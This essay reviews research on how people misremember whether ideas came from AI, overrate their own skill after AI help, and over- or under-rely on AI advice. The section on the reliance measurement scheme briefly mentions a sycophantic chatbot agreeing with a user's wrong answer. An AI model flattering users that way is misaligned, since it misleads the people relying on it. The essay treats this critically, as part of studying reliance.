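Zindulka and colleagues report most of these differences as odds, which are easy to misread:

odds of being right = chance of being right / chance of being wrong

For ideas, the odds of a right answer were 12.2 when people had worked entirely alone (92.4 / 7.6). They were 0.6 when AI had helped only with the idea, which is 95% lower, and 1.8 when AI had helped only with the sentence, which the researchers give as 86% lower. The share of right answers fell less steeply, by 55 percentage points in the first case and 28 in the second. For sentences, using AI only for the idea lowered the odds by 65% but accuracy by just 12.5 points.

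People who were right only 37.7% of the time had not merely forgotten, because guessing would have made them right half the time. The table suggests that they judged whose idea it was partly by who had written the sentence. On average, people were 37 percentage points more likely to claim an idea if they had come up with it alone, and writing the sentence alone had almost as large an effect, at 35 points.

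Perhaps people remembered or guessed who had written the sentence and assumed that the idea came from the same source. This would explain why they did better when AI had helped at both stages, where the assumption is correct, than when it had helped at only one. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that consistent use of AI supports memory, and suggest that people who must rely on memory use AI either throughout or not at all. But if people were only assuming that the idea and the sentence had the same source, consistency would improve their answers without improving their memory. Researchers could test this by showing people the ideas without the sentences.

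Some participants may also have been right to claim ideas that the study counts as made with AI. For example, a participant could have typed her own idea into the chat, asked for better wording, pasted in the reply and said a week later that the idea was hers.

### Remembering and guessing

A right answer can come from memory or from a lucky guess. To separate the two, Zindulka and colleagues fitted a multinomial processing tree, which models each answer as the result of a series of steps. A person either recognises the solution or doesn't, and if she does, she either remembers its source or guesses. According to research cited in *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?*, expectations about which source is likely affect the guessing but not the remembering.

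| Estimated chance | Ideas | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the solution | 86% | 86% |
| Remembering the source of a recognised solution | 39% | 62% |
| Guessing "with AI" after forgetting the source | 43% | 60% |

If s is the chance of remembering the source and g the chance of guessing "with AI", then for solutions that people recognise:

chance of being right about an AI idea = s + (1 − s) × g = 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43 = 65%

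chance of being right about one's own idea = s + (1 − s) × (1 − g) = 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.57 = 74%

People had used AI for half of the ideas, so unbiased guesses would have been "with AI" half the time. When guessing, though, they tended to credit themselves with the ideas and AI with the sentences. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that a half-remembered idea feels like one's own, whereas a fluent sentence looks like something a chatbot would write.

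The accuracy figures are consistent with the model's results for ideas. Averaged over both kinds of sentence, people claimed about 42% of the AI's ideas as their own and credited AI with about 22% of their own ideas. But for sentences, they made both errors at about the same rate, around 15%. The lean towards AI in the model's results may partly reflect sentences that people had never seen but thought they remembered, because the model applies the same guessing rate to those. The direction of the errors also affects what people conclude about their own skill.

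The model uses a single memory rate for all of a person's ideas, whether or not she used AI, so it can't show that AI weakened memory. The evidence for that conclusion comes from the accuracy figures.

Participants may also have worked out who wrote some sentences from clues in the text, rather than by remembering. When asked about their strategies, 58% mentioned such clues, including tone and British or American usage. Zindulka and colleagues doubt that these clues explain the results, because people in other studies could identify AI-written text only 50 to 55% of the time. But people can probably recognise their own writing more easily than they can tell a stranger's from a chatbot's.

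At the end, people estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. Their estimates were on average 12% above their scores for ideas and 6% above for sentences, so someone who got 40 out of 60 right would typically estimate about 45 for ideas and 42 for sentences. The comparison is imperfect because the scores also covered whether people recognised each solution, while the estimates covered only sources. Since every participant worked both with and without AI, the overall estimates also can't show whether AI caused the overconfidence.

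Confidence in individual answers was a worse guide. Participants made the most mistakes when AI had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence. Most of their answers about the idea's source were then wrong, but they rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average. They were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers, so they had little sense of which memories needed checking. For solutions they had produced entirely alone, they were about 11 points more confident when they were right.

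People who only read AI text may remember even less about its source. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content. In a surprise test, people recognised most of the statements. But when they had forgotten which website a statement came from, they remembered that it was an AI site an estimated 0% of the time and a human site 12% of the time. They also hardly ever remembered the specific website, so they may have ignored sources altogether, not just whether a source was human or AI.

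### Feeling like the owner and signing as the author

Source memory is a person's belief about who produced something, and a chat log can often show whether that belief is right. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes psychological ownership as the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it. Publicly naming an author is an action, which people can take for many reasons. A manager who signs a letter drafted by her assistant may remember exactly who wrote it, feel that it is hers because it expresses her decision, and sign it because that is customary.

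Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, found a gap between how people felt and how they acted. In July 2022, they asked 30 people to produce four postcards as if they were visiting New York. Participants wrote one themselves. For the other three, they edited up to 30 words of a text by GPT-3, chose one of three GPT-3 texts, or accepted the only text they were given. They then posted the cards on a website with a blank field for the author's name.

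When asked who each text should belong to, people mostly leaned towards the AI for the three cards it had helped with. Yet only six or seven of the 30 named it as an author or co-author of any given card. They had produced the cards in the same session, so they probably hadn't forgotten the AI's help. Some described the AI as a tool, while others worried that the recipient would be offended. People may also have taken the "author" of a postcard to mean its sender, in which case they weren't claiming to have written the words.

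In a second study that December, 96 people received a finished postcard and picked the authors from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3". Of these, 71 (74%) named the AI, compared with 23% of the people who had taken a finished card in the first study. The two studies differed in other ways, but seeing the AI on a list probably reminded people that they could credit it, or made doing so seem normal.

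The same people also received a postcard supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, and 79 of them credited a human ghostwriter. Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit AI less readily than humans. But they report a test statistic of 31.9 for this difference, and a standard test of paired answers could give at most 8 with these counts, so the difference of eight people may be less certain than the paper suggests. People's sense that the text belonged to the AI was only weakly related to whether they named the AI (a correlation of 0.24), and the link was similar for Sasha.

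Later research has mostly examined what strengthens feelings of ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) builds on Joshi and Vogel's finding that people felt more ownership of a story when they had written a longer prompt. It also cites studies in which people felt more ownership when the AI edited their text than when it wrote the text itself, and when they worked its suggestions in by hand rather than having them inserted automatically. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that writers felt more ownership when the AI attached its comments to particular passages.

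In several of these studies, people felt more ownership when they had done more of the work. According to the source monitoring framework, people also treat effort as a cue that an idea was their own. A writing tool that makes people work harder on AI text might therefore strengthen their sense of ownership and make them more likely to misremember the AI's ideas as theirs. Testing this would require measuring both ownership and memory for who produced each idea in the same people, and these studies focused on ownership.

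### Declaring AI use afterwards

Institutions sometimes ask people to declare their AI use long after the work is done. Zindulka and colleagues mention journals that change their rules after researchers have drafted a manuscript, and courts that ask lawyers months later which parts of a document AI generated. These declarations can be wrong because people have forgotten what the AI did, or because they remember but don't think it deserves a mention.

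Suppose a student's essay contains ten of a chatbot's ideas that she put into words and ten of her own ideas that the chatbot put into words. A week later, her teacher asks which ideas came from AI. If she answers as accurately as the participants did, she will name about four of the chatbot's ideas, leave out the other six, and wrongly add about four of her own. About half of her list would be wrong even if she were completely honest, and in ordinary coursework she might have to remember for months.

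How accurately people declare their AI use therefore depends on what they have to declare. The student would do better if her teacher asked which sentences the chatbot had written, since participants correctly identified at least 80% of those. She should find it easier still to say whether she used AI at all, because she only has to remember one occasion, although the experiment didn't test this. Rules that require people to credit AI for ideas depend on what people remember worst.

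Draxler's second study suggests that listing AI as an option on a form may help people who remember using it but wouldn't think to mention it. It won't help someone who sincerely believes that the chatbot's idea was hers. In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka calls it unrealistic to expect students to reconstruct their AI use from memory, and recommends documenting the process from the start.

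Honest memory errors also make it harder to punish false declarations fairly. The US Office of Research Integrity warns that even the most ethical authors can take over other people's ideas without realising it. A chat log can prove that an idea a student declared as her own came from AI, but it is much weaker evidence that she lied, particularly if she put the idea into words herself.

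## Inferring one's own ability from shared results

A student who remembers a chatbot's idea as her own may conclude that she is good at having ideas. Correcting her memory wouldn't necessarily change that conclusion. She could know exactly which sentences the chatbot wrote, look at the finished essay, and still believe she could have written something similar alone.

In *The LLM Fallacy*, Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) named this error after the large language models (LLMs) that chatbots run on, and defined it as treating work produced with an LLM as evidence of one's own independent competence. People can make this error whether or not the work is correct. If a chatbot writes a flawless letter in Spanish and the user concludes from it that her own Spanish is good, she commits the fallacy even though she was right to trust the chatbot.

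Kim and colleagues propose four causes that reinforce one another. Authorship is unclear, because the user's rough prompts and the chatbot's polished replies merge over several rounds. The output is fluent, and people associate fluent text with skill. The chatbot does work that might have shown the user what she can't do. She also can't see how much happened between her prompt and the reply.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Kim and colleagues say that its examples from programming, hiring and education are not meant as "controlled empirical validation", so the paper leaves open how common the fallacy is and which of the causes matter. A hidden process can't be enough to cause it, since a pocket calculator also hides its working, and presumably few people who use one come to think they are good at long division. Unclear authorship may not be necessary. Kim and colleagues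 cite a 2005 paper by Sieck and Arkes for the claim that people infer competence from results even when they know an aid helped them. If that is also true of AI, showing the chatbot's sentences in a different colour would remind users who wrote what, but might not change their opinion of their own ability.

Kim and colleagues also used LLMs to help draft and restructure the paper, and state that a human made all of its theoretical claims. If their theory is right, people can easily misjudge whether they or the LLM made such claims.

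### What one success shows

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a skilled person solves 90% of a certain kind of problem alone and an unskilled person solves 30%. Both have an AI that solves 90% of the problems, independently of whether they can. They succeed whenever either they or the AI find the answer, so they fail only when both fail:

chance of success with AI = 1 − (chance that the person fails × chance that the AI fails)

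skilled: 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%

unskilled: 1 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 93%

Suppose someone thinks she is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. By Bayes' rule, her odds of being skilled after a success should equal the ratio of a skilled person's chance of success to an unskilled person's. With the AI's help, this ratio is 99 to 93, which is almost even. If she ignores the help and credits the success entirely to herself, she will use 90 to 30 instead.

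| What happens | Belief that she is skilled, allowing for the AI | Belief that she is skilled, ignoring the AI |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 52% | 75% |
| Three successes in a row | 55% | 96% |
| One failure | 12.5% | 12.5% |

An unskilled person has an 80% chance of succeeding three times in a row with this AI. Most unskilled people who didn't account for its help when judging their own ability would therefore soon be almost certain that they were skilled.

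A better AI would not reduce this error. If the AI solved 99% of the problems, a success would be almost no evidence of her own ability, and her belief should stay at about 50%. If she ignored the AI's help, she would still raise it to 75%. Improving the model can shrink users' overestimates of their assisted scores by raising those scores, but it doesn't by itself raise their unaided ability.

A failure with AI, however, is as strong a sign of low skill as a failure when working alone. She fails only if the AI fails too, and the AI is equally likely to fail whether or not she is skilled, so its part cancels out of the ratio. In this example, someone who takes credit for successes and blames the AI for failures learns too much from her successes and too little from her failures.

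These results assume that she can recognise the right answer whenever she or the AI has found it. If she just copies the AI, neither success nor failure is evidence about her skill, and she would be right to blame the AI for failures. What she can infer also depends on the kind of help she gets. Suppose the AI only gives hints, which raise a skilled person's success rate from 90% to 95% and an unskilled person's from 30% to 50%. One success should then raise her belief that she is skilled from 50% to 66%, because she still had to do much of the work.

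This fits Monica Maier's argument in *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition* (2026) that people judge themselves better when AI supports their thinking and checking than when it replaces that work. Her paper reviews other research and likewise contains no new data.

### Tests with an answer key

The best-known evidence that people infer their own ability from shared results comes from experiments without AI. In *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception* (2011), Chance, Norton and colleagues gave some people a test with the answers printed at the bottom of the page, then asked them to predict their score on a second test without answers. National Geographic's *People don’t know when they’re lying to themselves* describes one experiment with 76 students. Those who had seen the answers predicted a score of 81% on the second test and the others predicted 72%, but the two groups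 did about equally well.

In another version, participants could earn up to $20 depending on their second score and how accurately they predicted it. Those who had seen the answers still overestimated their second score. Mind Hacks' *Downsides of being a convincing liar* (2015) reports that they earned 20% less than the others. A certificate for doing well on the first test raised predictions further, but only among people who had seen the answers. People who only imagined the experiment expected the answers to raise their first score but not to make them more optimistic about the second.

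*The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (Chance, Gino and colleagues, 2015) reports a follow-up experiment that shows how far people discounted the help. Seventy-one people took four ten-question trivia tests, and about half the participants had the answers to the first test. Everyone looked over each later test before predicting their score, so they could see that it came without answers.

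| | Answers on Test 1 | No answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score on Test 1 | 7.89 | 4.51 |
| Prediction for Test 2 | 6.28 | 5.46 |
| Score on Test 2 | 4.94 | 5.00 |
| Prediction for Test 3 | 5.72 | 5.06 |
| Score on Test 3 | 5.06 | 4.77 |
| Prediction for Test 4 | 5.53 | 5.03 |
| Score on Test 4 | 5.11 | 4.86 |

The answers raised scores on the first test by about 3.4 points but predictions for the second by only 0.8, so on average people discounted about three quarters of the benefit. This is a much smaller error than ignoring the help, though some people may have ignored it while others allowed for it fully.

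The overestimate fell from 1.3 points on the second test to 0.7 on the third and 0.4 on the fourth, as people saw how they did without the answers. But in another study with 148 people, a second answer key brought the overestimation back.

The follow-up doesn't establish that people who had seen the answers overestimated their scores on the second test more than the others did. Their overestimate was significant (1.34 points) and the others' was not (0.46 points), but a rough calculation from the published statistics gives a p value of about 0.08 for the difference. Francesca Gino, an author of both papers, has also faced allegations of data fabrication in other work, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a project that asks her co-authors whether she was involved in collecting data for their joint papers, has a page on the 2015 paper. The allegations and the page make independent tests more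 valuable, though neither is evidence of a problem with these experiments.

Other researchers have found similar results. *Fool yourself*, from Penn State, describes experiments by Sara Dommer, a marketing researcher at the university. In one, 195 people took a ten-question IQ test, and those who saw the correct answers highlighted overestimated how well they would do on a second test without them. In another, people unscrambled words. Those who saw the solutions and marked their own work credited their performance to their intelligence more than the control group did, and were more willing to call the task a good test of intelligence. *The Influence of Self-Control and Social Status on Self-Deception* also found that people who had answer hints predicted higher scores on the next test than people without hints did, and higher scores than they actually got.

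### Motive or timing

Chance and colleagues attribute their results to motive. The instructions allowed participants to check their answers but asked them to do their own work, so people who copied had a reason to tell themselves they had known the answers anyway. In the 2015 follow-up, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about self-deception overestimated their second score by more (a correlation of 0.40). Scores on a questionnaire about trying to impress others showed no such link.

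If the effect depends on people hiding something from themselves, it should be weaker with a chatbot they are allowed to use. A simpler possible cause, which also seems to operate in web search, is that people who get an answer at once never find out whether they could have produced it. *Harder Than You Think* (Fisher and Oppenheimer, 2021) reports eight experiments on memory and problem solving with 2,440 people. Participants judged themselves more accurately when help came after a delay or when they had to choose it. The benefit of a delay is easier to explain by the chance to try first than by a desire to feel clever.

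On this account, chatbots may or may not lead users to overrate their own ability. They reply within seconds, which leaves users little time to try the task themselves, but users normally have to ask first. A writing tool that completes sentences unprompted removes both the delay and the choice to ask, so its users should be the most likely to overrate how well they write without it.

### After help from an AI

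Few AI experiments have measured how well people think they would do alone, and those that have give the fallacy little support. In the first law-school experiment, people's estimates of their unaided scores didn't change, and in the fractions experiment by Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, people underestimated themselves whether or not they had practised with AI. The maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues fits the fallacy better, because students' exam scores fell but their view of their own learning didn't.

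Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found a rise in people's estimates of their unaided ability. Their 160 participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, first 40 pairs alone and then 40 with a simulated facial recognition system that was right 95% of the time.

| | Average |
|---|---|
| Estimate of own accuracy before starting | 71.9% |
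| Actual accuracy alone | 82.2% |
| Estimate after working alone | 64.2% |
| Actual accuracy with the system | 91.3% |
| Estimate, after using the system, of how they would have done without it | 69.1% |

After working with the system, people rated their unaided ability about five points higher, as the fallacy predicts. But they had underestimated themselves at first, so the increase made their ratings more accurate, even if the inference behind it was faulty.

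The rise may also have had nothing to do with the system. Nobody did the second half without it, and people's final estimate was still below the one they gave before they started. A first half that felt harder than it was may have discouraged them, and they then recovered. Carragher and colleagues mention this possibility.

In another face-matching study, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, participants estimated afterwards how accurate they had been without the computer. Their estimates correlated at only about 0.35 with their actual unaided accuracy, and about as strongly with their accuracy when the computer was helping, so the result can't show which of the two they had in mind.

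The wording of these questions may hide the fallacy, because asking someone how she would have done *without the AI* reminds her to subtract its help. In daily life, she is more likely to ask herself whether she is good at her job and to judge by a year of successful projects. In a stronger test, researchers would give a random half of participants an AI for several weeks. They would then ask, without mentioning the AI's earlier help, how well everyone expects to do on new problems, and set those problems with the AI switched off.

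### Credit and blame

People can also take credit for a single answer without changing their view of their ability. Psychologists have long found a self-serving bias, in which people credit success to their own ability or effort and blame failure on circumstances. People who work with a chatbot can also blame the chatbot for a failure.

Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, tested this with 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university. Each did 24 multiple-choice tasks on logic or probability, reading tables and graphs, or judging whether a claim was credible. They first answered alone and rated their confidence. Ren randomly assigned a third of them to continue alone and the rest to consult ChatGPT (GPT-5.4), with up to three messages per task, before giving a final answer. Half of the ChatGPT users also had to state, before finalising, their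 own reason for the answer, which part of the AI's explanation rested on evidence rather than fluency, and what would make them reject its recommendation.

The chatbot recommended the right answer on about two thirds of the tasks in both groups that used it.

| | Alone | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Final confidence, from 0 to 100 | 68.4 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
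| Wrong recommendations accepted | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |
| Attribution-bias index | – | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The clearest result is that students who got the reflection questions accepted wrong advice less often. Ren assigned people at random and the chatbot was about equally accurate in both groups, so the questions probably caused the drop. Students counted as accepting wrong advice if their final answer matched the chatbot's wrong one, even if they had already made the same mistake on their own. Students with the reflection questions also spent about 18 seconds longer on each task, which may explain some of the benefit.

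ChatGPT made students more confident, but also more accurate. If we read the ratings as percentages, students who worked alone and ordinary ChatGPT users were overconfident by about the same amount, 2.6 and 3.7 points respectively. Students given the reflection questions were slightly underconfident.

To measure credit and blame, Ren told students whether each answer was right, then had them rate from 1 to 7 how far the outcome was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. The first two ratings average to an internal score and the other two to an external score. The index combines them:

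index = ½ × [(internal − external, after right answers) + (external − internal, after wrong answers)]

Suppose a student's internal score is 5.0 and her external score is 4.5 after right answers, and the same scores are 4.0 and 4.3 after wrong answers. Her index is ½ × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.4, close to the average for ordinary ChatGPT users. That average is small, since the index can run from −6 to 6. The reflection questions halved the average, a difference of 0.41 standard deviations.

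But a positive index doesn't establish that anyone was wrong, because Ren had no independent measure of what caused each outcome. For example, a student who solves most tasks herself, and goes wrong mainly when she abandons a correct answer on the chatbot's advice, would be right to credit herself for her successes and blame the chatbot for her failures.

This also affects the comparison between the two groups. Ordinary ChatGPT users rated the AI's advice 0.46 points higher as a cause of their mistakes than the reflection group did. But by a rough calculation from the published figures, about 76% of their wrong answers matched wrong advice, compared with about 53% in the reflection group. The reflection questions may have reduced the share of mistakes the chatbot was to blame for without changing how fairly students blamed it.

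The index can't show that AI makes people more self-serving, either. Students who worked alone had no AI advice to credit or blame, so Ren rightly left them out of the comparison. Ren also didn't ask students how well they could do such tasks without AI, so the study doesn't test the LLM fallacy directly.

Ren also concludes that ordinary ChatGPT users underestimated how much they relied on it, but the figures behind this conclusion are inconsistent. The paper reports that 59% of final answers matched the chatbot's, but the share must have been at least 80%, given how often students were right and how often they accepted wrong advice. The 59% nearly matches the figure for how often students changed their answer to the chatbot's, so Ren may have confused the two. Ren then standardised the reported and actual reliance scores before comparing them. Standardised scores only show how a student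 compares with the others, so they can't show whether students in general underestimate their reliance.

The study is also limited because the students came from one university, the tasks were short, and GPT-5.4 got a third of them wrong. If the chatbot made fewer mistakes, students would have less bad advice to accept or blame, but more successes to take credit for.

### Taking the blame

People don't always shift blame onto AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The team was either two people or one person and an AI, and participants couldn't tell from the story which member was at fault. In some studies, participants imagined that they were the human member.

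On a 100-point scale, participants rated the human as 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other team member was an AI rather than a person, even when they were rating themselves. In the first study, they rated their own responsibility at 48 with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less autonomous. The researchers think participants therefore held the human responsible as the one who could have questioned or overruled the AI.

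These results are compatible with Ren's because Ren asked what had caused a wrong answer, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues asked who was responsible for a harm. A loan officer can think that the AI's advice caused her mistake and also that she should have checked it. The comparisons also differed, since Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human teammate and Ren compared success with failure. In addition, participants in the bank studies had made no real mistake, so they had little to lose by accepting the blame.

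### When the tool is always at hand

All this assumes that a person's ability is what they can do alone. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged that kind of assumption in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, whereas someone else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind.

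If they are right, a programmer who always has a chatbot open might fairly count what it does as part of her own ability. Koch comes close to this view, writing that when a novice produces expert work with AI, some of the competence is in the system. On this view, the programmer would not be mistaken to conclude from a working program that she is good at building such programs.

This reply is a sound objection to a careless version of the fallacy. Kim and colleagues define the error as a false belief about *independent* competence, but someone who says "I can build a website" may mean only that she can do it with her usual tools. If she will have those tools whenever she builds one, and her clients care only about the result, her belief is true. Researchers who ask people how good they are at something without saying whether AI is allowed may therefore mistake a difference in meaning for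 an illusion.

However, a chatbot is only partly like Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers stress that the notebook is always there, that Otto can consult it easily, and that he trusts what he finds without further thought. They also note that he accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure this is essential. A chatbot can be as handy as a notebook, but its user has usually never seen its answer before, and trusting that answer without further thought is often a mistake.

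The reply fails whenever she is predicting how she will do without the tool she succeeded with, as in an exam without AI, during an outage, or for a client who bans chatbots. The people in the answer-key experiments couldn't give this reply, because they had looked over the second test and seen that it had no answers. The reply also doesn't help much when an employer is choosing between candidates who all have the same chatbot, because what it can do is no reason to hire one of them over another.

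It also fails when someone has to check the tool, even if the tool is always available. In the worked example, the skilled person solves 99 of 100 problems with the AI and the unskilled person solves 93. The six extra successes all come from problems the AI got wrong. Asking the same AI to check its answers may not find those errors, since it can repeat the reasoning that produced them. If the problems are product descriptions, six more errors may not matter, and the unskilled person could think of the AI's ability as her own without harm. If they are drug doses, the hospital needs to know whether she can catch such errors herself.

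## From misjudgment to over-trust and misplaced reliance

A nurse who uses a chatbot to work out drug doses has to decide each time whether to accept its figure or keep her own. She may reject correct figures if she overrates her own arithmetic, or accept wrong ones if she overrates the chatbot. But a mistaken belief affects the dose only if it changes what she does. People sometimes act sensibly despite mistaken beliefs, or badly despite accurate ones, so researchers have to measure beliefs and actions separately.

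### Trust and reliance

Trust is a belief about how good the AI is, and reliance is acting on its output. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust, which is the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable.

The nurse could have this attitude towards the chatbot and still do every calculation herself because the hospital requires it. She could also distrust the chatbot but accept its figures because she is in a hurry. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. Schaffer and colleagues found the reverse, according to He and colleagues. People who considered themselves very familiar with the subject of a game trusted an intelligent assistant more but relied on it less.

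People's stated trust in an AI only roughly predicts how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI followed its advice more often. But the correlation was 0.43, so stated willingness accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues devised a scheme, which He and colleagues use, for judging whether someone relies on an AI too much or too little. A person answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. The scheme covers the cases where either the first answer or the advice is right, but not both.

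| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on herself |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Two percentages then describe how she handles disagreement:

correct AI reliance = share of right advice she adopts when her first answer was wrong

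correct self-reliance = share of right first answers she keeps when the advice is wrong

Someone who always copies the AI gets 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it gets the reverse. If researchers averaged the two measures, both people would score 50%. The measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples adopted more right advice than those who saw explanations based on features of the case. But they kept fewer of their own right answers than people who saw no explanation.

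The scheme misses some errors. If a sycophantic chatbot agrees with a person's wrong answer, the person never has to choose between two answers, so the scheme doesn't count the case. The scheme also requires the person to give a first answer of their own, and many chatbot users never form one.

A more basic difficulty is that the scheme judges decisions by their outcomes. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), one common definition of appropriate reliance is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Nobody can do this consistently without already knowing the answers. If the nurse gets 80% of one kind of calculation right and the chatbot gets 99% right, she decides well by accepting its figure, even on the one occasion in a hundred when it is wrong. It therefore helps to judge her decision by what she could reasonably have known when she made it.

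### When to follow the AI

If only accuracy matters, a person should follow the AI on an item when

estimated chance that the AI is right > estimated chance that she is right

An invented example shows how different misjudgments affect this choice. A person takes a test in which half the items are easy for her and half are hard. She gets 90% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones right, while the AI gets 70% of each kind right.

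| What she does | Easy items | Hard items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works alone | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Always follows the AI | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follows the AI on hard items only | 90% | 70% | 80% |

If her estimates are accurate, she follows the AI only on the hard items and gets 80% right overall. If she overrates herself and thinks she gets 75% of the hard items right, she under-relies on the AI, working alone throughout, and gets 65%. If she overrates the AI and thinks it gets 95% right, she always follows it and gets 70%, because she over-relies on it for the easy items, where she would have done better on her own.

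She can also lose accuracy without any bias. Suppose she correctly believes that she gets 65% right overall and the AI 70%, but she can't tell easy items from hard ones. She will follow the AI on everything and get 70%. Her poor sensitivity lowers her accuracy by ten points, as much as overrating the AI does.

Being able to tell the items apart some of the time may not be enough. If she recognises a share q of the easy items as easy and the same share of the hard items as hard, her accuracy is:

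½ × [90q + 70(1 − q)] + ½ × [70q + 40(1 − q)] = 55 + 25q

This equals 70 when q is 60%, so choosing item by item beats copying the AI every time only if she sorts more than 60% of the items correctly.

Some misjudgments don't change whether she follows the AI. If she thinks she gets 60% of the hard items right but really gets 40%, she still follows the AI on them, because 60% is below the AI's 70%. If she overrates both herself and the AI by five points, all her choices stay the same.

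The AI's accuracy also determines which misjudgments do harm. If it got 95% of both kinds right, she should always follow it, so overrating it would not lose her any points. If she overrated herself and worked alone, she would lose 30 points. The remaining danger of relying too much on such an AI is that she stops looking for the few errors she could have caught. The rule also leaves out the time it takes to work alone and the practice she gets from it.

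### Overrating oneself

Gaole He and colleagues tested whether people who overrate themselves rely too little on AI. They had 249 people answer two sets of six logic questions, answering each one first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on four questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. Those who overestimated their scores relied on the AI less than the others, as the rule predicts.

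However, the underreliance may have come first. Suppose two people each estimate that they got five out of six right. One takes the AI's good advice and gets five, while the other ignores it and gets three. Only the second overestimated her score, and she may have done so because she ignored the advice. Participants estimated their assisted scores, so the estimates don't show how well they thought they could do alone, which is the belief that matters for the rule.

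The researchers also tried to change how people assessed themselves. Some groups answered four practice questions, then saw the correct answers and explanations of their mistakes. This made their self-assessments more accurate, but the overall improvement in reliance and scores was not statistically significant. People who had underestimated themselves then relied on the AI less appropriately and scored lower.

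He and colleagues suspect that these people came to think they were better than the AI. The practice questions could have encouraged this, because the AI was wrong on half of them but only a third of the others. A person who learns to judge her own ability correctly but now underrates the AI can make worse choices than before. The tutorial also taught people something about the task, so even a clear change in reliance wouldn't have shown that better self-knowledge caused it.

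*Knowing (Not) to Know* provides stronger evidence. In its experiment, 149 German estate agents had to predict the listing prices of four flats to within 10%. For each flat, they could predict the price themselves or leave it to an AI, whose figure they couldn't see. Some agents, chosen at random, first saw charts of how features such as living space affected the AI's predictions in general.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
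|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own predictions | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Actual accuracy of own predictions | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Belief about the AI's accuracy | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Predictions left to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average price error, including delegated cases | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The explanations made agents less overconfident, mainly by lowering their confidence. The agents also left more predictions to the AI, and the average error fell by almost half. It would have been lower still, at €113,524, if the AI had made every prediction.

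Because the researchers assigned the explanations at random, we can be fairly sure the explanations caused the changes in both confidence and delegation. We can be less sure that the drop in overconfidence caused the extra delegation. The researchers estimate that this drop accounted for about 23% of the increase in delegation, and greater trust in the AI for about 31%. But they did not vary confidence or trust independently, so these estimates depend on assumptions about the other ways explanations might affect people.

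This result is compatible with the earlier experiments in which explanations made people accept wrong advice, because those explanations accompanied each recommendation and could make it more persuasive. The estate agents saw only the AI's general approach, before they began, and no recommendation. A second experiment suggests that explanations lower people's confidence when they reveal that the AI's approach differs from their own. For example, an agent might notice that the AI gives weight to something she has always ignored, and begin to doubt her own method. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to agree or disagree with the AI's approach, so other differences between the two groups might explain the pattern.

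### Telling hard cases from easy ones

The second experiment also shows that people's sensitivity can be poor. The researchers recruited 200 finance and insurance workers to predict whether borrowers had repaid loans, and analysed the results of 152. The workers could again leave each prediction to an AI. An earlier sample had shown which loans people usually judged correctly.

| | Easier loans | Harder loans |
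|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the earlier sample | 80.5% | 46.2% |
| Confidence without explanations | 69.8% | 67.5% |
| Confidence with explanations | 66.2% | 61.0% |

Without explanations, people were only about two points more confident on the easier loans, although the earlier sample had been 34 points more accurate on them. They were therefore much like the person in the example who can't tell easy items from hard ones.

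Explanations widened the confidence gap to about five points, so sensitivity improved a little. Delegation rose from 53.5% to 59.1%, and the share of correct predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. The increase in delegation was clear only for the harder loans, where people had the most to gain from it. But explanations lowered confidence on the easier loans, where people were already underconfident. The researchers warn that some experts may delegate work they would have done well.

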